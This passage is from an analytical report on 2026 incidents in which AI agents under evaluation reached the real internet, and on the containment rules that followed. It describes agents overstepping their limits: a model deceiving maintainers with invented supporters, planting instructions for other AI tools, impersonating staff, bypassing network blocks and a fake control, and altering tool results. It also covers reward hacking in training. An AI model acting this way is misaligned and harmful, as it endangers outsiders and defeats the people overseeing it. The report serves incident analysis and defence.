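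The developer was also partly responsible for the failure. Anthropic wrote in the prompt that there was no internet access, and it supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards. Neither company checked the connections thoroughly before the tests or watched the logs closely enough while the agents worked. Anthropic admits this and says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

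### A faulty test or a badly behaved model

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An operational failure is a mistake in how people set up or supervise the test, while an alignment failure is the model tending to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for this view, since the connection was open, the prompt was false, and a capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack something. Anthropic also saw no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal.

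A month later it had changed its position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames poor operational security, but adds two faults in the models:

- **Motivated reasoning**: The models may have interpreted evidence of a real internet connection in ways that let them go on believing in the simulation.
- **Recklessness**: A model was willing to do harm on the real internet in order to complete a narrow task.

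One likely reason for the change is that AISI reported its own incident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so being falsely told it had none could not explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had described both faults in documentation for earlier models, which weakens any suggestion that the bad prompt created them.

The July explanation was weakest for Opus 4.7. A false prompt can explain why a model initially treats a real company as fictional. It can explain why the model carries on after recognising that the company is real only if the model still thinks it has permission, and in two of the four runs Opus 4.7 reasoned that it did. The false prompt gave Mythos 5 some basis for its mistake, but the model also used poor arguments to dismiss good evidence.

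OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence of misbehaviour because its agents had to defeat working controls to reach the internet, they attacked a company they knew was real, and many recognised that the attack was out of scope. But OpenAI also made serious operational mistakes, including the shared service and the decision to let the June run continue. Its report has separate lessons for security and alignment.

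The two explanations overlap, because flawed training tasks can cause faults in a model. In April, Anthropic stopped making changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks, configuration errors and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Some flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects the remaining flaws contributed to its incidents.

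To test this suspicion, Anthropic trained a Claude model on 80 environments it knew were vulnerable to cheating. In the experiments described earlier, this model attacked a simulated Hugging Face, while the production models did not. The result shows that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents, because this model was trained only on flawed tasks, which is much more extreme than the training Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 received.

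The expected number of break-ins depends on both kinds of failure. It equals the number of runs, times the share in which an agent has a route to outsiders, times the chance that an agent with such a route attacks someone. Suppose a developer carries out 100,000 runs, 1% of them have an open route, and an agent attacks in 1% of those. The developer should expect 10 break-ins. Cutting either percentage to 0.1% would reduce that to one.

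Testers can check for open network routes before a run begins, but a model's tendency to use them is much harder to measure. This is a good reason to fix the network first, whichever explanation one prefers. Doing so would probably have been the quickest way to prevent Anthropic's incidents, because the connection was open before the agents did anything.

The calculation is less reassuring for OpenAI, because its agents created their own way out. The share of runs with a way out therefore depends on the model as well as the sandbox, and a more capable or persistent model can increase both percentages. A sandbox that contained last year's model may fail to contain a newer one, even if the sandbox's settings haven't changed.

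## Incident reports: tests given internet access on purpose

A sandbox can work as designed and still let an agent harm strangers if the tester has connected it to the internet. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 targeted real software developers. In October, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task that required no hacking, and the agents spent hours trying to get into another organisation's website.

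### Why AISI left the connection open

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across two cyber ranges to compare a new range with one it already used. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems. The agents had access to the open internet, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off.

AISI says it gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to know what a model could do for a capable human attacker, who would also be online. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests and common at other organisations.

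AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents told to break into something had the loosest network restrictions. This is the opposite of matching containment to risk. AISI had judged the looser restrictions acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

### What the agents did with it

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. A single agent running Mythos 5 took most of these actions in one sustained effort.

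Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of that effort from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub, the code-hosting site, for words related to its fictional scenario. It found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the task, and proposed a harmful change to the project's code. It also invented people to vouch for the change. When a stranger warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and timed a supportive comment from one of its invented people so that it would look independent.

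The agent also sent messages and files to real people, and left instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read them. The project's maintainer refused the change. AISI says the most serious attempts failed and that it has found no resulting harm, but that in several cases only human vigilance stopped them. For example, according to the timeline, a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. A less careful person might have opened the code on an ordinary computer.

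The open internet connection also let runs affect each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. Separate virtual machines cannot isolate runs if every agent can read and write on the same public website.

No agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The virtual machines protected AISI, as intended, but not people outside it. AISI had given the agents direct internet access, so they did not need to find a hidden route.

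### How AISI found out, and what it blames

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

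The response to the alert was fast, but the alert came late, since the behaviour had started on 25 July. Detection was also partly luck, because ordinary web traffic was permitted and an agent that never used Tor would probably have taken longer to detect.

AISI names several causes:

- **Persistence**: The agent kept looking for ways to solve a difficult task, and some of those ways involved deceiving people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone.
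- **Faulty instructions**: In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.
- **Open access without dedicated monitoring**: AISI had no system for watching this evaluation as it ran.
- **No explicit prohibition**: AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed telling.

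The faulty instructions don't fully explain the agents' behavior, because some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. A prohibition would probably have helped only a little, since Mythos 5 often ignored reminders about scope in Anthropic's replays. Open internet access seems to be the most important cause, because closing the connection would have protected outsiders no matter what the agent did.

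AISI is now building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Martin, in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, praises these changes but notes that the test ran the week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. He argues that AISI's own incident would not have happened if it had made the changes then.

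### An impossible task and a real website

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing models. Trajectory Labs asked agents to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. It wanted to see whether they would overstep when they had no legitimate way to succeed.

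Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three events in October, in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and reports that no private data was accessed. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives this sequence:

- **20 October**: About 40 agents began searching Epoch's live site for administrators' credentials and private evaluation records. Epoch noticed and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its employees. Within three hours, it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch's own staff, and 36,411 requests to a decoy service it had set up. Trajectory discovered the activity by reading the agents' records and told Epoch the next morning. They agreed to continue on a local copy of the site.
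- **23 October**: Some agents worked out that the site was a copy and found their way back to the real one. Trajectory added further blocks, and agents got around those too.
- **26 October**: Epoch agreed to take part in more tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. They sent its decoy service over 65,000 more requests.

The 36,411 requests average about three a second and roughly 900 per agent. They show how persistent the agents were, but they are a poor measure of danger because Epoch had planted the service that received them. Some of the impersonation also happened over a channel Epoch had opened for the agents.

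According to Trajectory, the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the API's built-in protections switched on. TecnoAndroid reports that Epoch did not independently verify which models were involved, so the case is better evidence about how Trajectory designed its test than about Gemini.

If Trajectory is right that protections were on, its agents did something similar to AISI's in what was not meant to be a cyber test. This also complicates a common explanation of AISI's incident. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. Trajectory's instructions may have mattered more, since an order never to give up pushes agents unusually hard when a task is impossible.

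### Why the local copy did not protect the original

Testing agents on a copy of a website protects the original only if the agents can't reach the original. Trajectory's test redirected the site's domain name to the copy, but the real site was still reachable at its IP address. After Trajectory blocked the IP addresses the agents were using, one agent switched to another IP address.

Trajectory then installed a proxy to stop direct connections. An agent still obtained Epoch's public pages through an outside service that fetches web pages on request. This route had two steps, like the one through the package mirror in the four-node example.

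The agents also shared a cache of software packages, which they used as a message board. OpenAI had described the same weakness in its report two months earlier. On a copy of the site that Trajectory had deliberately made vulnerable, one agent completed the task with a method another agent had shared, so success on an "impossible" task did not even show what a single agent could do.

Trajectory finally tried environments with no network and gave the agents a fake control that appeared to block the connection. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. Three runs are very few, and even if the true rate were only 37%, agents would disable the control three times in a row about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). But the design is good because it tests whether an agent will try to open a forbidden connection when no real connection is available.

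Trajectory says it never told the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. It admits that it should have asked Epoch's permission and that it had too few safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. It now recommends strict isolation for such tests, even those unrelated to cyber security. Geekweek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the researchers had to stop testing.

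### The dispute over internet access

Security companies have kept their sandboxes offline for a generation so that the software they study cannot harm anyone else. After the summer's incidents, some of them began to argue for more internet access in AI tests, according to Bloomberg's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, makes the main argument for access, which is that measuring a model's capabilities requires getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav and others suggest giving certain models controlled access, which is less access than AISI allowed. Irregular has a stake in the question because it sells such evaluations and its misconfigurations contributed to several of the incidents.

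Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, says that models are already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intends it. He is right, but this supports monitoring those tests more strongly than it supports giving more tests internet access.

Open internet access may well reveal unexpected behaviour sooner, but it can harm people who have not agreed to the risk. AISI's incident, for example, exposed behaviour that AISI had never seen before. Evaluators can now study much of that behaviour in simulations, but only because agents had already targeted real people.

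On the other side, Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network at all, and Trajectory now favours full isolation. Martin's slightly different objection is that someone who can stop the agent should watch every test live. He quotes Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

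Monitoring limits the damage but does not prevent all of it. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, according to Claims Journal. At the speed of the first Epoch event, agents could send about 6,000 requests in that time. A monitor on an open connection therefore has to block actions automatically, because a person responding to an alert will often be too late.

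The two sides also disagree about how much harm was done. Martin considers it negligible and arguably zero. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne says there may be victims nobody knows about. Bernadett-Shapiro's view fits the evidence better, because neither of the organisations Anthropic first contacted had noticed an intrusion. Martin is right, though, that no public report describes lasting damage.

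### Options between open and sealed

AISI's two reasons for internet access call for different things. If agents only need tools, a package mirror with no outside connection is enough. Imitating an attacker who can search the web and contact people is harder, and each way of doing it has a weakness:

| Option | What the agent can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Saved copies of websites and documents | The agent cannot open a page that nobody saved |
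| Filtered proxy | Live websites that the tester permits | A permitted site may pass requests on or publish what it receives |
| Simulated internet | Invented sites and people that respond | Building it is expensive, and the agent may recognise it |
| Consenting target | A real website whose owner has agreed | The owner cannot consent for other people or services |

AISI's new network controls are a form of filtering, and Lahav's controlled access would presumably need something similar. Trajectory first combined a copied website with filtering, then moved to isolation. Anthropic and AISI have used simulated environments to study earlier incidents. The last option is Epoch's arrangement of 26 October. It made the test acceptable to Epoch but would not have covered other parties, such as the company that runs the page-fetching service.

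Filtering an agent's web access by type of action can fail. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on at least ten outside websites between May and July, including a chemistry wiki and the personal sites of two Polish technology workers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had allowed these agents to read the web but not to post. That restriction failed on some older sites that accept edits in unusual ways. Testing agents on recorded pages avoids the problem because no outside site receives their requests.

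For most tests, a mirror and a large set of recorded pages seem the best starting point. A tester who thinks this makes the agent's score too low can run some of the same tasks with closely monitored live access and compare the results. The comparison needs many runs, because a difference as small as 30 of 60 tasks solved with recorded pages and 33 of 60 with live access could easily be chance.

The developers whose models took part have said little about which option they prefer. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI called for the industry and outside evaluators to improve standards for test environments, while Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test agents safely.

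### Why the incident rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's July review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times as high, but this ratio compares out-of-scope actions with break-ins and doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's tests were.

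The biggest difference is that all of AISI's agents had internet access, while only an unknown share of Anthropic's did. If Anthropic's connected agents had gone outside the test at AISI's rate of 8.2%, about 73 runs would have produced all six of its cases (6/0.082). The actual number of connected runs may be much larger, which would mean Anthropic's agents went outside the test less often than AISI's. The published figures are not enough to tell whether they did.

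The organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. By Anthropic's definition, few if any of AISI's ten runs would count.

The mix of models matters as well. All but one of AISI's ten runs involved Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
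|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

Without Mythos 5, the rate would have been 1 in 79, or about 1.3%. The 8.2% figure therefore depends heavily on how often AISI ran that model.

The rates also depend on how each organisation chose its runs. AISI's 122 runs came from the one evaluation that had set off an alarm, which makes a high rate more likely. Anthropic searched a much larger collection, most of which nobody had reason to suspect. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's first review missed the Opus 4.6 incident, so its count of six was a minimum, though adding that case would raise its rate only from about 4 to 5 in 100,000.

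ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* argues that the summer's cases were distinct failures of containment, configuration, authorisation and benchmark integrity, and warns against treating them as one escape repeated four times. Pooling them into a single rate would hide the differences testers need to know about.

AISI's confidence interval is also too narrow, because the calculation assumes the runs were independent. AISI's agents left accounts and instructions that later agents used, so some of the ten runs may have gone wrong because an earlier one had. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 23%.

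### What a clean record can prove

Five of AISI's seven models did nothing out of scope in their 44 runs. By the rule of three, if an event never happens in *n* independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. For these 44 runs, the bound is about 7%, so the five models could still go out of scope fairly often.

The rule estimates how high the true rate could be before a clean record would be surprising. If the chance of an incident in each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a small *p*, this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to about 5% when *np* is 3. The bound is therefore *p* = 3/*n*. A tester who wants to show that incidents happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would need about 30,000 clean runs.

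Those runs have to be independent, and they may not be if they share a configuration file. Suppose one configuration in 20 accidentally allows internet access, and agents go outside the test in 8% of runs when it does. Across many configurations with the same number of runs, the average incident rate is 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%.

Suppose a tester builds one configuration and completes 10,000 runs without an incident. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the incident rate, about 13 times lower than the average rate. Nineteen in 20 testers would get this result because their configuration happens to be sound. The bound is valid for further runs of the same model on the same configuration, but not for the next configuration the tester builds. If that one is faulty, 1,000 runs would produce about 80 incidents.

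The same problem can affect a scenario as well as a network setting, as with the fictional company name that matched a real domain. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its initial review of the name missed the little-known domain, and that the vast majority of runs still stayed inside the simulation. Every run had the same fault, so a tester who saw only the runs that stayed inside it would not have known about the fault.

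Counting configurations makes more sense than counting runs when the question is about future tests. If a tester has built 20 configurations separately and none has led to an incident, the upper bound is 3/20, or 15% of configurations. Even this assumes that each had enough runs to expose a fault. Checking the network before a run takes far less work than trying to prove it safe through a long record without incidents.

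Past runs with earlier models also provide only limited evidence about how a new model, such as Mythos 5, will behave. AISI had accepted open internet access based on its judgement about earlier models. When it published its report, it was still auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour, so it did not yet know whether it had happened before.

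## Rules that keep a test out of production systems

Thousands of clean runs in one test environment are weak evidence about the next one, so evaluators need rules that they apply each time they build or change a test. Developers and governments wrote many such rules in the months after the July incidents. The most detailed official set from the United States is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. It uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order told US agencies to change the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

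### A written scope and someone who can stop the test

Companies that hire penetration testers to break into their networks agree in advance on what the testers may touch. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists the usual terms of such an agreement: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, a duty to notify the client if the tester comes across production data, and terms for keeping and destroying evidence.

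A scope for the office assistant could fit on one page. The assistant may use only the invented company's mail server, file store and bank. The run ends if any traffic leaves the sandbox, if a real person's data appears, or if the monitoring fails. The page also names the person who approved the test and the person on duty who can end it without asking anyone.

Naming that person addresses a failure at OpenAI in June, when staff traced an alert to the right test and advised that it could continue. Under the US practices, organisations should also start or resume a training run or evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI now requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe enough.

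Approval takes time. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that safety cases and its demand for stronger evidence of good behaviour slow its releases. People can also start approving requests out of habit, as Claude Code's users did. One way to limit this is to approve a specific model in a specific configuration, so that people need new approval only when either changes. Under that rule, AISI might have reconsidered open internet access when it began testing Mythos 5.

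A penetration tester who finds an unfamiliar company's server can phone the client and ask about it. OpenAI's agents did not habitually ask, and some thought they had no way to reach a human. SC Media also notes that a test's scope can be correct while its environment is set up incorrectly. The Claude models that broke into real companies were in an environment that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had meant to connect to the internet, and a better list of targets would not have removed that connection.

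### Separate credentials and databases

Suppose a company keeps its real payroll in a database called "payroll" and a test version in "payroll-test", and the same password opens both. An agent clearing out old test records will delete the real payroll if it leaves off the suffix, even without escaping from anything or intending any harm. If its password opens only the test version, the same mistake produces an error message.

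NIST, NSA and CISA apply the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets access only to what its task requires. They also recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. OpenAI's shared package credential broke both rules. Australia's official guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026), adds that credentials should be short-lived and easy to revoke. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to customer data or to its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

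Keeping the test system separate means building and maintaining two versions of everything, and over time they stop matching. If someone adds a column to the real payroll and forgets the test version, the assistant may pass its test and then fail on the real system. The tester can avoid this by regularly copying the structure of the production database without its rows.

Before the first run, the tester should try the test password on the production database and confirm that it fails. This check covers only the credentials the tester issued, so a test also needs limits on where its agents can connect. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with keys strangers had left exposed online.

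### Internet access as an exception

Before its incident, AISI gave agents in its cyber tests internet access by default. Now someone has to actively justify that access. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has tightened its internet controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its evaluations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests to make these changes and resumed most evaluations at the end of September.

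Anthropic has set rules for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

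OpenAI's rules depend on the risk of the work. High-risk research jobs are not allowed any direct or indirect route to the internet and can use only a service that supplies stored web pages. Other jobs can get live pages through the same service if someone approves the case. By November, OpenAI had decided that training its most advanced models should involve no live internet access.

A justification for giving the office assistant live web access would have to name the sites it needs and explain why saved copies would not do. It should also say who will watch the traffic and who outside the company the assistant could affect. For most office tasks, a few saved web pages will probably be enough. The rule is a bigger drawback for cyber tests, where a sealed sandbox may understate what an attacker with a search engine could do.

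### A task that can be solved

Several of the year's incidents involved agents that had no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic therefore asks its evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding similar checks.

The most dependable check is for the task's author to write a solution and run it inside the sealed sandbox with the same tools the agent will have. A solution that works on the author's own computer may rely on a file that the sandbox can't download. Rerunning the solution between batches also catches a target that has gone offline, as happened to Anthropic's internal research model.

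Writing solutions to check 500 tasks, at three hours each, would take one person about nine months. Tests at the limit of human knowledge can't be checked this way, because nobody has the solution. For those, the tester can use strict isolation and let the agent report that it is stuck without losing credit. In Anthropic's replays, the option to report being stuck reliably ended one model's search for other targets, though nobody has shown that it works as well on models trained to be more persistent.

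### What to tell the agent

Anthropic asks evaluators to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits in every prompt. It asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access".

The difference matters when the network is misconfigured. If the connection is open, the second sentence is false, and an agent that believes that sentence has a reason to treat a real company's website as part of a simulation. The instruction applies either way. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise giving agents clear limits and rules of engagement.

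A statement of scope can be true without revealing everything. The tester can say "pay invoices only through the payment tool" without mentioning the hostile email or that the bank is invented. A propensity test would be worthless if the tester had to disclose these details.

The drawback of a clear prohibition is that it changes what the test measures. The tester learns whether the assistant obeys orders, but not whether it would respect limits that any employee would take for granted without being told. Both results are useful, so a tester with a sealed sandbox can run the test with and without the prohibition, and should publish the wording with the scores.

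Instructions can't replace a boundary that keeps an agent out of production systems. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. In the replays of Mythos 5, reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns, and an agent may work for days after it reads its instructions.

### Who checks the isolation

Anthropic and Irregular could have caught their misunderstanding about internet access if their agreement had assigned one company to test the network before each batch of evaluations and send the other the results. This arrangement takes little work, but it gives the developer an awkward amount of control if the evaluator is supposed to be independent. An agreed list of checks would limit that problem.

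Under Anthropic's new rules, the evaluator also uses the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model inspects the configuration, then tries to escape, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The US practices allow AI systems to attack the controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

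A model's failure to escape the sandbox provides limited reassurance. If it fails in 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Repeated attempts by one model are not fully independent, because it may overlook the same weakness every time. It may also do better later, when it has a task to finish and a much larger budget.

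SC Media raises the question of whether an evaluator that discovers after three months that it configured a test incorrectly can tell its customer which runs were affected. Most contracts apparently leave this open. The article compares this with the records that software companies keep when they change a live system, which show the version, the configuration, who approved it and what changed. An evaluator could store the same details with each run, along with the result of the network check, because the configuration alone shows only the intended setup.

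### Monitoring and the decision to stop

AISI detected its incident through general security monitoring after about three days. A monitor built for a particular test can react much sooner because it can check the agent's actions against the assigned task. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect when a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape, or unexpectedly online. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must use a monitor that has the test's scope and follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

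Anthropic had to modify the classifier for training, where a model that gets caught might learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well. This is one reason to be careful about moving a control from one setting to another.

OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The run in June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but the new rule would have required staff to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false.

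The two periods add up to an hour, which is too long if an agent is contacting outsiders. The rule therefore suits ambiguous behaviour, such as an odd note in a shared folder, while contact with outsiders has to be blocked automatically. The rule also depends on people answering their pages. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November, which gives each research job an identity number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. Once someone decides to stop the job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused, so a breakdown cannot leave agents running unsupervised.

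Cutting off the model may not stop what it has already started. If the office assistant has written a script that sends a message every second, the script will presumably keep running until someone shuts down the sandbox. A stop procedure should cut off the model and shut down the sandbox, and the Australian guidance advises testing the procedure in advance.

Automatic stops also interrupt runs that broke no rules. If a monitor wrongly flags one tool call in 1,000 and a typical run has 200 calls, about 18% of runs will be stopped by mistake (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Longer runs will be interrupted more often, so the completed runs will overrepresent easy tasks. The tester should report interrupted runs separately and not count them as failures.

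### An unlisted host

Suppose the payroll test is running 40 copies of the office assistant at once. Their sandboxes may contact only the test's own mail server, file store and bank. At 2 p.m., one assistant's sandbox tries to connect to another address. The operator on duty has authority to stop the test, a security responder is on call, and the test owner is the person who approved its scope.

| Time after the attempt | Who or what acts | Action |
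|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Network gateway | Blocks the connection and alerts the harness |
| 1 minute | Harness | Cuts off the model, freezes the sandbox and pages the operator |
| 5 minutes | Operator | Checks the gateway's log for traffic that got out, from this run or the other 39 |
| 10 minutes | Operator | If any did, disconnects all 40 sandboxes, cancels their credentials and calls the responder |
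| 30 minutes | Responder | Reports what caused the attempt, who owns the address and what it received |
| 30 minutes, if the cause is still unclear | Operator | Pauses all 40 runs |
| Same day | Test owner | Contacts the address's owner if anything arrived, and decides whether to resume |

These times are only an example, apart from the 30-minute limit, which follows OpenAI's rule, and the order of the steps matters more. The harness freezes the sandbox instead of deleting it because the files inside may be the only evidence of what happened. The operator looks at the other 39 runs early because they share a configuration. The operator can disconnect everything before anyone knows the cause because the agents could do more harm while people investigate.

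The cause may be trivial, such as the mail program checking for updates. The operator can then switch off the updater and restart the run, losing about an hour. Adding the update server to the allowlist would be quicker but would give all 40 assistants access to everything that server offers.

Alternatively, the assistant may have obeyed the hostile email and tried to post the payroll file to a website. The gateway blocked the attempt, so no data got out, but the test found a serious weakness. This would not count as a "control incident" under the US practices, which define the term as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition treats actions caused by an attacker's hidden text as instructed, because it concerns whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

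That distinction is useful for studying why agents misbehave, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to stop a test. If a stranger receives real salary data, the harm is the same either way. The stop condition should depend on whether the agent has connected to a production system, and investigators can classify the cause later.

### After the run

The tester has to read the record of a test even if no alarm went off. Anthropic admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A small sample will probably miss rare events. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the 141,006 runs in its July review, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six break-ins (1 − 0.99⁶).

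Having software review every run and people read the suspicious ones is more realistic. AISI reviewed its 122 runs this way. It has since released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Reviewers should also compare transcripts with network logs that the agent can't edit, because some of OpenAI's agents altered their tool results.

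The tester then cancels every credential the agent used, including any it obtained for itself, and removes the accounts, files and messages the agent left behind. AISI worked with GitHub on this cleanup. It matters for later agents as well as for outsiders, because later agents in AISI's test found and reused the accounts that an earlier one had left. Investigators need copies before the tester removes anything, and The Vanguard USA reports that the US practices call for preserving the model and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting agents, the organisation should also confirm that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work.

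Anyone the agent affected needs to hear about it quickly. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the two arranged to inform the users the model had contacted. Other notifications took much longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a system there. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a May breach involving Gemini.

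Much of that delay may have come before anyone at the company knew. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. Such a channel is cheap and might have helped the charities and programmers who received mail from AI Village. It won't help people who never notice the intrusion, so developers also need to search their own records.

Publishing a mistake lets other testers avoid it, although Trajectory gave its agents a shared package cache despite OpenAI's report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, slides from a workshop it held in May 2026, distinguishes the continuous exchange of lessons among developers, researchers and governments from formally notifying an authority. A developer might share a near-miss with other laboratories the same week and still need months to complete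 an official report.

A careful developer that discloses what it finds can look worse than one that never searches its records. Rules requiring every developer to search would reduce this disadvantage.

### How far the rules bind anyone

Most of the official rules are advice:

| Rules | Whom they apply to | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration-test agreement | The two parties that sign it | Assumes the environment works as both parties believe |
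| US practices | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Most of the text concerns the organisation running the agent |
| Australian guidance | Organisations testing AI for cyber security work | Does not cover production environments |
| Anthropic's rules | Evaluators of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards | Do not apply to customers using safeguarded models |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Wider access for outside testers also means more places where a test can go wrong |

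The EU code's rule on access for outside evaluators makes sense for measuring capabilities, but it puts the least restrained models in environments that the developer doesn't run. The incidents at Irregular show why a contract that grants such access should also specify who checks the network.

In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the government also plans procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including how to contain them and support the people affected.

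A TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complains mainly that the US practices were not written for the organisations harmed in the recent incidents, none of which was training or testing an agent at the time. He wants companies to keep their own records of what agents do in their systems instead of relying on what the agent reports. He has a commercial interest in security products, but the point about records is sound, since two organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing.

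The lack of advice for potential victims is less clearly a serious flaw. A rule that makes testers seal their sandboxes protects every potential victim, including those who could never afford a security team. Advice to victims would still help when that rule fails.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

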